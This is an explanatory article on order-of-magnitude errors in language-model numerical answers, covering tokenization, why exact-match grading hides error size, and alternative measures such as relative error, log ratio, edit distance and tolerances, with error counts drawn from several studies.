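# Order-of-magnitude errors in language-model numerical answers, and how to measure them

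## What is an order-of-magnitude error?

An order-of-magnitude error is an answer that is too large or too small by a factor of about ten or more. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make these errors in ordinary arithmetic. For example, 400 × 3,000 is 1,200,000. A model that answers 120,000 has the 12 right but writes four zeros instead of five, so its answer is a tenth of the correct value.

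One missing character can make a number ten times too small because of place value, which means that a digit's value depends on its position. In 1,200,000 the 1 means a million because six digits follow it. If only five follow, the 1 means a hundred thousand, and the 2 drops from two hundred thousand to twenty thousand. The missing character need not be a zero. Without its 4, 1,234,567 becomes 123,567, which is still about a tenth of the original. An extra zero, or a decimal point one place too far to the right, makes the number ten times too large. A missing letter in a word is much easier to notice. A reader who sees "milion" knows the writer meant "million", but can't tell from 120,000 alone that a zero is missing.

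### How a model writes a number

A language model writes numbers as text, producing them from left to right in tokens, the units in which it reads and writes. The number of digits in a token depends on the model. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 uses one token per digit, and Gemini 2.5 appears to do the same. The paper also reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 split a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any one or two remaining digits in a shorter final token, and that Claude Opus 4.1 seems to follow the same scheme. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists the Qwen models among those that use one digit per token and the newer Llama models among those that use up to three. The older GPT-3 had tokens for common strings of characters, so 710 might have its own token while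 711 had none, as *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains.

The three-digit scheme splits 1200000 into 120, 000 and 0, and 120000 into 120 and 000. The right answer and the wrong one therefore begin with the same two tokens, and a difference of more than a million depends on whether the model writes one more 0 or stops. With commas, the two answers differ from the first token. In the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that Singh and Strouse tested, each comma is a separate token, so 1,200,000 begins with the token 1 and 120,000 begins with the token 120.

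A person doing long multiplication on paper works from right to left and finds out at the end how many digits the result has. A language model has to write the leading digits first. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that the model must therefore infer the scale as it writes, because the start of a numeral doesn't show how long it will be. Reading numbers poses a similar difficulty. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator built into a language model, notes that in Llama 3.1 8B the fourth digit from the left always falls in the second token, but its place value depends on the length of the whole number. The fourth digit, 2, means two thousand in 8302080 but two hundred in 830208.

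Token size also affects how much a model must work out at once. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a model with one-digit tokens only has to find the next digit at each step, whereas a model with longer tokens has to find all the digits of a chunk such as 347 together. Either kind of model can still misplace a digit.

### Exact match

Tests of arithmetic usually grade by exact match, a rule that counts an answer right only if every digit is right. The rule suits a calculation, which has one correct result that a computer can check. But it has only two outcomes:

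| Answer to 400 × 3,000 | Distance from the true value | Answer divided by true value | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 1,200,001 | 1 | 1.0000008 | wrong |
| 1,300,000 | 100,000 | 1.083 | wrong |
| 120,000 | 1,080,000 | 0.1 | wrong |
| 12,000,000 | 10,800,000 | 10 | wrong |

Exact-match scoring gives the same mark to an answer that is off by less than one part in a million as to one that is off by a factor of ten. If all of a model's errors grew from the smaller size to the larger, its score would not change.

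One common remedy is to allow a tolerance. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions for business use, treats exact match as an allowed error of 0.0 percent and also reports scores at looser settings. If the truth is 543 million, an answer of 543.1 million fails at 0.0 percent and passes at 0.1 percent. A tolerance usefully accepts near misses, but it still marks every answer outside it as wrong, whether the answer is off by a third or by a factor of a thousand. Distinguishing those errors requires measuring their size, as a relative error or a log ratio.

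Exact match also depends on how the grading program extracts the number from the model's reply. Bie and colleagues remove commas and then take the run of digits closest to the correct sum. If the sum is 1234, a reply that first gives 1234 but ends with 9999 as its answer passes, while "1 234", with a space, fails.

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, had the opposite problem with a stricter program, which accepted scientific notation written as 1.494e4 but not as the more common 1.494 × 10^4. Mistral Small 4, an openly available model from the French company Mistral, scored 0.5 percent on 1,000 questions that contained scientific notation. The same replies scored 99.6 percent after Atta-Duncan converted the notation, so nearly all the "errors" were correct values in a format the program could not read. A very low exact-match score is a reason to look at some raw answers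 before drawing conclusions about arithmetic.

### Four errors that look alike

The answer 120,000 is a power-of-ten error, meaning that the digits are about right and only the place value is wrong. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as off by a power of ten if it lies within 5 percent of the true value multiplied or divided by 10, 100 or 1,000. If the true value is 1,200,000, then 123,000 is a power-of-ten error by this rule. An answer of 87,000 is not, because its digits are wrong, but it is still an order-of-magnitude error, since it is nearly fourteen times too small. It would fall into the paper's "catastrophic" class, which covers relative errors of 50 percent or more, but so would 600,000, which is half the true value. Neither class matches order-of-magnitude errors exactly, so the paper's counts of either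 class are not exact counts of order-of-magnitude errors.

Getting one digit wrong is different from making an order-of-magnitude error. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) gave Llama 3 8B sums of several numbers. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to err with 633 or 823 than with 831 or 834. When the sums had between four and eight terms, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and often it was not the last one. These mistakes can look like place-value errors because the answer is off by a round number such as 10 or 200, but the other digits keep their places. The answer 633 is 24 percent too low. As long as the number keeps its length, one wrong digit can change its value by at most a factor of nine, which happens only when a 1 followed only by zeros becomes a 9, or the reverse.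 For 1,200,000 the worst case is 9,200,000, a factor of 7.7.

In a unit or scale error, the wrong factor comes from a unit, a prefix or a word such as "thousands", even though the arithmetic may be correct. In an example from Atta-Duncan, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimeters each, and the question asks for the total length in meters. Mistral Small 4 correctly wrote that 11 × 330 = 3630 centimeters, but gave its final answer as 3630 meters instead of 36.3 meters.

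This is a power-of-ten error, because the digits are right and the value is a hundred times too large. "Power-of-ten error" describes the wrong answer, while "unit error" describes where the factor came from, so one answer can be both. Here the line of working shows where the factor came from, but often there is no such line. Of the 301 wrong answers that Mistral Small 4 gave to 1,000 questions with converted units, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Atta-Duncan thinks this fits a model that copies a count of small units into an answer in large ones, but adds that the output cannot show what happened inside the model.

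Metric units make the two kinds of error hard to tell apart because their conversion factors are powers of ten. An answer in minutes instead of hours, by contrast, is 60 times too large, and its digits will usually look wrong as well. Confusion is a greater risk in radio engineering, which uses two power scales with similar names, dBW and dBm. The same number represents 1,000 times as much power in dBW as in dBm. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore give no credit for a confused unit or a wrong order of magnitude in *WirelessBench*, a test for models that manage mobile networks, though they forgive small imprecision. They attribute 23 percent of all errors to "unit/magnitude confusion" and 18 percent to arithmetic. The 23 percent includes both unit errors and other errors of size, so it doesn't show how many came from units alone.

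A model can give a poor estimate of an unknown quantity without making a calculation error. For example, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual recall, asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. A model that doesn't remember the figure from its training text has to guess, and its guess may be ten times too low even though it hasn't dropped a zero. Such answers need a different standard from calculations. *SimpleQA Verified* gives an allowed margin in the answer key for each approximate quantity, but requires an exact match for things like counts up to 50. A margin would be inappropriate for 400 × 3,000, where an answer of 1,250,000 is wrong even though it is close.

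### Three ways of answering

A model can produce a numerical answer in several ways, and an error rate measured for one is a poor guide to the others. To multiply 400 by 3,000, for example, it can write the answer directly, write out its reasoning first (4 × 3 = 12, and two zeros plus three zeros make five), or pass the multiplication to a calculator or a short piece of code and copy the result.

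*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) compared eight leading models of the time on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. With little or no reasoning, the models were very good at addition but very poor at multiplication and division. Their results improved only when they could reason at length, and a single calculation then took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. A user may therefore learn almost nothing about a model with reasoning switched on from its failure rate for direct multiplication, even if that rate is correct.

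The difficulty of the problems also matters. Kreitner and colleagues found addition nearly solved, while Bie and colleagues reported that every model they tested without code got worse at addition as the numbers grew. These findings are compatible because Bie and colleagues used numbers of up to 100 digits and asked for "just the answer". The one model in their study that could run code, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, did far better. It still made some errors, either because it did not use code or because it miscopied the result, which can drop a zero from a correct answer.

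A calculator is exact only for the operation it is given. As Kreitner and colleagues note, the model still has to identify the right calculation and set it up correctly. In the carpenter's boards problem, a calculator would also have returned 3630, and the unit "meters" would still have been wrong.

It can be hard to know which route a model took. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, but they could not see what the commercial systems did internally, so they treat those scores as upper bounds. Atta-Duncan ran Mistral Small 4 with its reasoning mode off, but it still wrote a line of working about the boards. Comparisons between routes can also be skewed by differences in the information available, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge of their own results. GPT-4o scored 68 percent on their test when answering directly, and a system with tools scored about 85 percent.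 But the tools included a simulation of radio signals as well as a calculator, and the simulation gave the second system information that the first lacked, so the gap does not measure arithmetic.

A chatbot may calculate one answer itself and use a tool for the next. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors in small models, notes that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often call a tool for larger calculations, but still make mistakes. A model may not use a tool for a small calculation such as 400 × 3,000.

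## Which measures show that an answer is off by a factor of ten?

Exact match does not distinguish small errors from large ones, so researchers use other measures to find the size of an error. Most of these build on four basic ones. In the formulas, *a* is the model's answer and *t* is the true value.

- Absolute error is |*a* − *t*|, the distance between the two numbers.
- Relative error is |*a* − *t*| / |*t*|, the same distance divided by the size of the true value.
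- The log ratio is log₁₀(*a* / *t*), the base-10 logarithm of the answer divided by the true value. It is +1 for an answer ten times too large and −1 for one ten times too small.
- Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other.

For a true value of 1,200,000, and ignoring commas in the edit distance, they give:

| Answer | Error | Absolute error | Relative error | Log ratio | Edit distance |
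|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,199,000 | slightly too small | 1,000 | 0.0008 | −0.0004 | 3 |
| 120,000 | one zero missing | 1,080,000 | 0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| 1,200 | three zeros missing | 1,198,800 | 0.999 | −3 | 3 |
| 12,000,000 | one extra zero | 10,800,000 | 9 | +1 | 1 |
| 1,200,000,000 | three extra zeros | 1,198,800,000 | 999 | +3 | 3 |
| 0 | no value at all | 1,200,000 | 1 | undefined | 6 |

Absolute error is the least useful of the four measures for finding power-of-ten errors. Dropping three zeros from an answer gives an absolute error only 11 percent larger than dropping one. It also depends on the size of the numbers in the question. Answering 1 instead of 10 gives an absolute error of only 9, while an error of a million in a sum of several trillion may be rounding.

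### Relative error favors answers that are too small

Relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the true value, puts questions with large and small answers on one scale, but it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. A positive answer that is too small always has a relative error below 1, because it lies between zero and the true value. One dropped zero gives 0.9, two give 0.99 and three give 0.999. Answers that are too large have no such limit, so one extra zero gives 9, two give 99 and three give 999.

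A program that always answered 0 would score better on relative error than a model that got every digit right and then added one zero. The program's error would be 1 each time, and the model's would be 9.

In *Analyzing ChatGPT's Mathematical Deficiencies*, Cheng and Yu measured the relative error of an early-2023 version of ChatGPT as an average percent error. ChatGPT got no multiplication right once the numbers had four digits or more, but its average percent error on those problems ranged from 0.1 to 20.1 percent. Many of the wrong answers must therefore have been close, which exact match could not show.

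The same measure is very sensitive to an extra digit. For 78,093 + 34,269, which is 112,362, ChatGPT answered 1,123,162, an error of 900 percent. With 100 questions in each test, that one answer adds nine percentage points to the average. An answer of 11,236, with a digit missing, would have added less than one. In this example, whether the digit is extra or missing matters far more than where an extra digit falls. An extra 1 gives an error of 898 percent in the thousands place and 900 percent in the ones place, although Cheng and Yu warn that the position can also change the percent error drastically.

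A small change to the formula removes the asymmetry. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), which tests how precisely a number can be recovered from a model's internal activity, takes the larger of *a* / *t* and *t* / *a* and subtracts 1. Both 120,000 and 12,000,000 then have an error of 9, and an answer a thousand times too large or too small has an error of 999. This measure gives the same information as the log ratio, except that it doesn't show whether the answer is too large or too small.

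### The log ratio

The log ratio grows by one for each extra zero and falls by one for each missing zero. Its value can also be a clue to the cause of an error. A value very close to −1 suggests a dropped digit, while +1.78, a factor of 60, may mean the model gave minutes instead of hours.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, trained Pythia models to add and multiply, with one, two or three digits per token. Exact match on multiplication was too low to be informative, so they averaged the absolute log ratio, |log(*a* / *t*)|, which they call "relative error". They note that this measure gives extra weight to answers of the wrong length and depends mostly on the leading digits. Both biases are useful for finding factor-of-ten errors. When they replotted their results with the conventional relative error, the multiplication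 curves became too unstable to interpret, probably because a few answers with extra digits dominated the average.

Their formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, so a value of 1 could mean a factor of ten (base 10) or about 2.7 (natural logarithm). Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the error, so a model that always drops a zero gets the same score as one that always adds a zero.

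A measure that keeps the sign of the error shows whether answers are too high or too low, which can be the main finding. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used signed errors when they gave 15 openly available models Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up or measure. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the changeover typically at about two million. These errors came from poor estimation rather than dropped zeros, but a signed measure would also reveal a systematic slip in arithmetic.

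The two researchers counted an estimate as having the right order of magnitude if its log ratio was between −0.5 and +0.5, which means it was within a factor of about 3.2 of the true value. For a true value of 1,200,000, estimates from about 380,000 to 3,790,000 qualify. They called an error catastrophic if the log ratio was beyond 2 in either direction, which means the estimate was more than a hundred times too large or too small.

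The log ratio is undefined when an answer is zero or has the wrong sign, because neither zero nor a negative number has a real logarithm. Fortuna and Bertalanič used only the 529 questions, out of 557, whose true answer was a positive finite number, but a model can still answer 0 or −1,200,000 when the true value is 1,200,000. Removing the minus sign before taking the logarithm would give −1,200,000 a log ratio of 0, the same as a perfect answer. Relative error is defined for both answers, but it is only 1 for zero and 2 for the wrong sign, compared with 9 for an answer ten times too large. It is safest to count zeros and wrong signs separately and report those counts next to the log ratios.

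### Counting digits

Comparing the number of digits is a simple way to find answers of the wrong size, but it is unreliable near powers of ten. If the true value is 100,100, an answer of 99,900 has one digit fewer but is only 0.2 percent too low. An answer of 100,000 has the same number of digits as a true value of 999,000 but is almost ten times too small.

The wireless benchmark by Tong and colleagues gives zero to any answer whose exponent in scientific notation differs from the correct one by at least 1. It then gives the remaining answers full marks if they are within 1 percent of the true value, 0.9 within 5 percent, 0.7 within 10 percent and zero beyond that. Under the exponent rule as written, an answer of 99,900 (9.99 × 10⁴) gets zero when the true value is 100,100 (1.001 × 10⁵), although it is only about 0.2 percent off. The exponent rule doesn't affect the scores of true order-of-magnitude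 errors, which are more than 10 percent off and would get zero anyway. It changes only the scores of close answers on the other side of a power of ten, though it can still help to label errors.

Answer keys can cause the same problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič also used Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, whose key records only the power of ten. If the true value is 9,500,000, the key lists 10⁶, so a model that correctly answers 9,500,000 gets a log ratio of +0.98 and appears to be almost ten times too high. The researchers point out that the key shifts all the errors upward.

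*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a broad test of how models handle numbers, reports a measure called "dlength". It adds the difference in the number of digits before the decimal point to the difference in the number after it. In the paper's example, the true value is 31415.92653582 and the model writes 425.925535321. The answer has two digits too few before the point, which makes it about 74 times too small, and one digit too many after it, which is harmless. The dlength is 3. An answer with the right value and three extra decimal places would also have a dlength of 3.

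### Edit distance

Edit distance measures how different two numerals look. In the table, 1,199,000 is less than 0.1 percent off but has an edit distance of 3, the same as the two answers that are off by a factor of a thousand. An answer that is ten times too small because of a dropped zero has an edit distance of only 1.

Zhou and colleagues report a normalized edit-distance score alongside their log measure. They subtract the edit distance from the length of the longer numeral and divide by that length, so identical numerals score 1. They chose this score because it matches how similar two numbers look to a person. If the correct answer is 1,200,000, then 120,000 scores 0.86 and 1,199,000 only 0.57. The answer with a missing zero scores higher because it looks more like the correct one, which is also why a reader overlooks the error.

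Buszydlik, Dobiczek and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming for Large Language Models At Scale*, found that GPT-3.5's answers had similar edit distances on two tasks but very different relative errors. On sums and products of numbers between 1,000 and 10,000, fewer than half the answers were exactly right. The answers were wrong by 1.4 characters on average, but their average relative error rounded to 0.0 percent. On algebra puzzles with much smaller numbers, the answers were wrong by 1.5 characters on average, and their average relative error was 381.5 percent.

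In one of their examples, the model gave the product of 9,163 and 3,584 as 32,843,072 instead of 32,840,192. Three characters are wrong, but they are all in the second half of the number, so the error is less than 0.01 percent. In a two-digit answer, one wrong or extra character can make the value several times too large or too small. Buszydlik and colleagues also divided the edit distance by the length of the true answer, which gave 17.9 percent for the calculations and 78.9 percent for the puzzles. This separates short answers from long ones, but the result is still small when a long number is missing a zero.

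Yang and colleagues instead score the share of correct digits, aligning whole numbers from the right. This "digit match" is stricter about a dropped zero, because every digit to the left of the gap moves into the wrong column. But if the correct answer is 1,200,000, then 120,000 and 1,199,000 both score 4 out of 7.

Edit distance is more useful when combined with the log ratio, because an edit distance of 1 and a log ratio close to +1 or −1 together identify an extra or missing digit. ChatGPT's 1,123,162 is an example, although the extra digit was a 1, not a zero.

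### Caps and bounded scores

Relative error has no upper limit, so one huge mistake can dominate an average. To prevent this, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) capped the relative error of each answer at 10 in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, which tested models on MATH 401, a set of 401 calculations. They also assigned an error of 10 to replies with no number.

The measure did show differences that accuracy did not. Two versions of the model Galactica each got 45.14 percent of the calculations right, but the larger had an average relative error of 1.30 and the smaller 0.69. More than a third of this gap arose because the larger version more often gave no number, which scores 10 points, and not because of the size of its wrong numbers. It gave no number in 3.99 percent of cases, compared with 1.75 percent for the smaller version.

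The cap also gives errors of very different sizes nearly the same value. One extra zero gives 9, while two extra zeros, six extra zeros and a blank reply all give 10. Missing zeros still give less than 1, so the cap reduces the asymmetry but doesn't remove it.

Yuan and colleagues divide the error by the true value or by 1, whichever is larger. This avoids division by zero, but it turns the measure into an absolute error whenever the true value is below 1. If the correct result is 0.05 and the model answers 0.5, the conventional relative error is 9 and theirs is 0.45.

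In *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) score answers to questions about dates and durations with a measure called sMAPE. They divide |*a* − *t*| by |*a*| + |*t*|, where *a* is the model's answer and *t* is the correct one, and average the results. Each result is between 0 and 100 percent. Llama-3.3-70B ranked first among their models by exact match, but Qwen2.5-14B ranked first by sMAPE.

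This measure gives an error of about 82 percent to both an answer ten times too large and one ten times too small. When two answers are equally far from the true value, it penalizes the lower one more. If the true value is 100, an answer of 50 gets 33 percent and an answer of 150 gets 20 percent. The measure separates very large errors poorly because they all score close to the limit of 100 percent. Asked how many days the Ingenuity helicopter took to reach Mars, Llama-3.3-70B made an arithmetic mistake and answered 0.057 instead of 418. That answer is more than 7,000 times too small and gets 99.97 percent, while an answer of 4.18, which is 100 times too small, would get 98 percent. An unreadable reply gets 100 percent.

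For Fermi problems, *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) uses a score that starts at 1 and loses a third of a point for each factor of ten between the answer and the true value, with a minimum of 0. The paper describes this as full marks for any answer of the right order of magnitude, but under the formula an answer twice the true value gets only 0.9. The score suits estimates but is far too generous for calculations, because a model that drops a zero still gets two-thirds of the marks.

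The table below compares these scores for a true value of 1,200,000. High values are bad in the first two columns and good in the last two.

| Answer | Relative error capped at 10 | sMAPE | Fermi score | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,199,000 | 0.0008 | 0.04% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 120,000 | 0.9 | 81.8% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 99.8% | 0 | 0.57 |
| 12,000,000 | 9 | 81.8% | 0.67 | 0.88 |
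| 1,200,000,000 | 10 | 99.8% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | undefined | 0.14 |

### When a tolerance is the better test

A tolerance turns relative error into a pass or a fail. *ChartAgent* (2025), a paper on a system that answers questions about charts, describes 5 percent as the standard tolerance in its field. If the correct answer is 1,200,000, this tolerance accepts anything from 1,140,000 to 1,260,000, so every order-of-magnitude error fails, whether too high or too low, as do zero and answers with the wrong sign. Because each answer only passes or fails, the asymmetry of relative error no longer matters, and no single answer can dominate the total.

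This makes a tolerance the better test when the only question is whether an answer is good enough to use. It also suits true values that are themselves approximate, such as the height of an unlabeled bar in a chart. A true value of zero needs special care. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) divides the error by the true value or by 0.00000001, whichever is larger, so in practice only an answer of zero passes.

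A 5 percent tolerance is too loose for values that a model can get exactly right. As *EvoChart* (2024) points out, it accepts 1995 in place of 2008. That benchmark allows the 5 percent only for values that a reader has to estimate from the chart, and *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years. One question in *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned financial records, asks for a percentage change whose correct value is 9.11, and the accepted range is 9.1054 to 9.1146. In 8 of 30 attempts the answer was 9.13, which comes from a printed subtotal that disagrees with the account's rows. Even a 1 percent tolerance would have accepted that answer.

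A tolerance can also miss an order-of-magnitude error if the grader checks only part of the number. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a set of college-level science problems, allows a 5 percent error but stores the power of ten as part of the unit. An answer of 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m is stored as 2.2, with 10⁻³¹ m as the unit. If a grader compares only the 2.2, it will also accept a model's answer of 2.2 × 10⁻²⁸ m, which is a thousand times too large.

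Grading the same answers at several tolerances gives an idea of how far off the failures are. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026) rescored 2,169 measurement questions about CT scans at four levels:

| Model | Within 5% | Within 10% | Within 20% | Within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meissa SFT agent | 79.0% | 84.7% | 92.7% | 98.8% |
| M3D-Phi3 FT | 73.4% | 84.0% | 96.2% | 99.7% |
| Meissa FT | 69.7% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 100.0% |

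Most of the answers that failed the 5 percent tolerance were near misses. The paper states that the models rank the same at every tolerance, but the order of these three reverses at 20 percent. The agent with the most answers within 5 percent also has the most answers that are more than 50 percent off. The models chose from listed options, which limits how far off an answer could be.

Tolerance levels have to be wide enough to separate large errors from moderate ones. *ChartAgent* uses six, from 0.1 to 15 percent, and an answer that is 20 percent off fails all of them, just like one that is a thousand times too large. Raising the percentage doesn't solve this, because an answer with a dropped zero passes at 90 percent and an answer of 0 passes at 100 percent. Wide levels work better when expressed as factors of the true value, such as 2, 10 or 100, which is the same as setting limits on the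 log ratio.

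## How often do models get the size of a number wrong?

Few studies count power-of-ten errors directly. Those that do report rates from 2 in 5,000 answers to more than one in four, depending on the model and the kind of problem. Some other tests don't count these errors but give enough detail to put an upper limit on the number.

### Counts on word problems

Zuo and colleagues counted power-of-ten errors on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small, openly available model, on about 7,500 of the problems and tested it on 1,319 others, grading only the final number. They compared the standard training method with one that adds a penalty based on the distance between numbers.

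| Final answer | Standard training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 726 | 762 |
| 1,000 times too large | 1 | 0 |
| 100 times too large | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times too large | 9 | 4 |
| 10 times too small | 3 | 3 |
| 100 times too small | 2 | 2 |
| Right except for the sign | 0 | 2 |
| Near miss (off by at most 1, or by at most 1 percent) | 32 | 41 |
| Any other error of 50 percent or more | 331 | 283 |
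| Any other error | 214 | 221 |

With standard training, 16 answers were off by a power of ten, which is 1.2 percent of all answers and 2.7 percent of the 593 wrong ones. Eleven were too large and five too small. This is weak evidence of a tendency to overshoot, because 16 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

Some of the 331 other large errors may also be order-of-magnitude errors, so the total could be anywhere from 16 to 347.

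### How many of the 16 are coincidences?

A wrong answer can land near ten times the true value by accident. Zuo and colleagues allow a 5 percent tolerance, so an answer counts as a factor-of-ten error if it falls between 9.5 and 10.5 times the true value. On a logarithmic scale, this window has a width of log₁₀(10.5 / 9.5), or 0.043, which is 4.3 percent of the distance from one power of ten to the next. If the 347 answers with errors of 50 percent or more were spread evenly on that scale, about 15 would fall into such a window by chance, compared with the 16 that actually did.

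An even spread is unlikely, though. Someone who leaves out a step in a word problem often ends up with half or three times the right answer, and no window is that close to the true value. If only 100 of the 347 answers were far enough off to reach a window, chance would produce about four matches. Round numbers increase chance matches. Word problems are full of quantities like 5, 20 and 100, so a model that answers 200 instead of 20 may have multiplied by a 10 that didn't belong in the calculation.

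Chance could account for a few of the 16 or nearly all of them, and only checking the written solutions could show which. A narrower window, such as 1 percent, would have helped, because an even spread would then give about three chance matches instead of 15.

Atta-Duncan counted only answers that were off by an exact power of ten, which makes coincidences much rarer. The test covered four openly available models, one of them in two compressed versions. On questions asking for sums of volumes in scientific notation, such as 8.23 × 10³ liters, 2 of the 5,000 replies were off by an exact power of ten. Another 212 contained no readable answer, mostly because the model ran out of space.

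Mistral Small 4 made no power-of-ten errors on those sums, but it made 265 on the 1,000 questions with converted units. Of these, 96 were off by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000. The other models got between 97.1 and 99.9 percent of the same questions right, so at most 29 of each model's 1,000 answers could have been off by a power of ten. Changing how a question presents its quantities can evidently raise a model's rate of these errors from zero to more than a quarter.

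### Can training reduce these errors?

Language models normally learn from a penalty called cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token. If the correct digit is 3 and the model gives it a probability of one half, the penalty is the same whether the other half goes to 4 or to 7, although 4 is closer to 3.

Zuo and colleagues added a penalty that depends on distance. At each position where the correct token is a number, they take the model's probabilities for the number tokens alone and rescale them to add up to 1. They then subtract the ideal probabilities, which are 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. This leaves a residual *r* for each token, and the main part of the penalty is

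Σ *K*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢ *r*ⱼ, with *K*ᵢⱼ = exp(−(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over all pairs of number tokens, *v* is a token's numerical value and σ is 2. *K* measures how close two values are. It is 0.88 for 3 and 4, but only 0.14 for 3 and 7. In the example, the penalty is 0.06 if the other half of the probability goes to 4 and 0.43 if it goes to 7. A smaller part of the penalty discourages neighboring digits from having very different residuals.

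The number of power-of-ten errors fell from 16 to 10, mainly because the number of answers ten times too large fell from nine to four. Zuo and colleagues think this supports their claim that the method suppresses answers of the wrong scale. The counts are too small to establish that, since chance alone can easily move a count of 16 by four in either direction. The fall from 331 to 283 in the other large errors is more substantial.

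It is also unclear how the penalty would prevent a misplaced zero, because it does not directly penalize a number for having the wrong length. Qwen2.5 uses one token per digit, so the penalty compares single digits rather than whole numbers. If the model writes an extra zero where the number should have ended, the correct token is not a digit, and the added penalty is zero. If the model stops too early, the rescaling removes the probability of stopping from the calculation. The penalty could therefore reduce these errors only indirectly, for instance through fewer wrong digits in the steps before the answer.

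### Multiplication without written working

When small models multiply without writing out any steps, most of their answers can be wrong but still about the right size. *Close enough?* tested five such models on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. These included every possible problem up to two digits by two and random samples of the longer ones. Each prompt contained only the two numbers and an equals sign. Accuracy ranged from 25 percent for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8 percent for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

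The study doesn't count power-of-ten errors, but the average error it reports for one model limits how many there can be. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 percent of answers right, which leaves about 7,400 wrong. The wrong answers had an average relative error of 1.1 percent, so their relative errors add up to about 81. An answer with a dropped zero adds 0.9 to that total, and one with an extra zero adds 9. At most, then, about 90 answers were ten times too small, or nine were ten times too large. Ninety is 1.2 percent of the wrong answers and 0.5 percent of all answers. The true number must be lower, because the other wrong answers also add to the total.

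The errors were small because of which digits were wrong and how far off they were. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, but a wrong tens digit changes a five-digit product by less than 1 percent. In the higher columns, many wrong digits were off by only one: 64 percent in the ten-thousands column and 85 percent in the hundred-thousands column. The wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct ones in 92.7 percent of cases, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance.

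These results may not carry over to other small models. The odd-even pattern was weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Gemma 4 E2B got 0.8 percent of the largest problems right, and the study reports no average error for it.

An informal test by Yadav (2026), in *When LLMs Multiply!!*, measured size more directly, by checking whether each answer had the right number of digits. Yadav gave five older small models a few hundred multiplications each, mostly of two- and three-digit numbers, and asked for only the result:

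| Model | Exactly right | Right number of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 79% |

The figures in the last column are less impressive than they look. The product of two three-digit numbers has six digits about 83 percent of the time and five digits otherwise, so a program that always wrote a six-digit number would score more than 80 percent without multiplying anything. Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B scored lower than that. The two models that scored 100 percent must have estimated the product's size more accurately than such a program would.

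With the same kind of prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 92 percent of additions exactly right and gave the right number of digits in 99 percent, so its low score on products does not reflect a general failure with numbers. Giving it more room to answer hardly improved its multiplication. Yadav could recover the approximate size of the product from the model's internal activity before it had written any digits, which suggests that the model has trouble producing the exact digits. Small models do much worse on quantities they have to guess. On Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi problems, the median error was a factor of about 72.

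### How far can a model go without an error?

An average success rate can hide mistakes on easy problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) instead measures the "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model gets every problem right. For multiplication, a problem's size is the larger of its two factors. Finding the horizon means testing every pair of numbers in order of size until the model makes a mistake.

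Without tools and told to give only the result, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126, meaning it got all 15,876 products of whole numbers from 1 to 126 right. It therefore made no order-of-magnitude errors in that range. Its first failure was 127 × 82, which is 10,414. It answered 10,314, which has one wrong digit and is about 1 percent too low.

The horizon depends on the wording of the question. For Qwen2.5-14B it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts, so a horizon measured with one prompt does not guarantee correct answers with another. The horizon can also be low when accuracy is high. Qwen2.5-72B got 98.6 percent of products up to 99 × 99 right, but its horizon was only 42.

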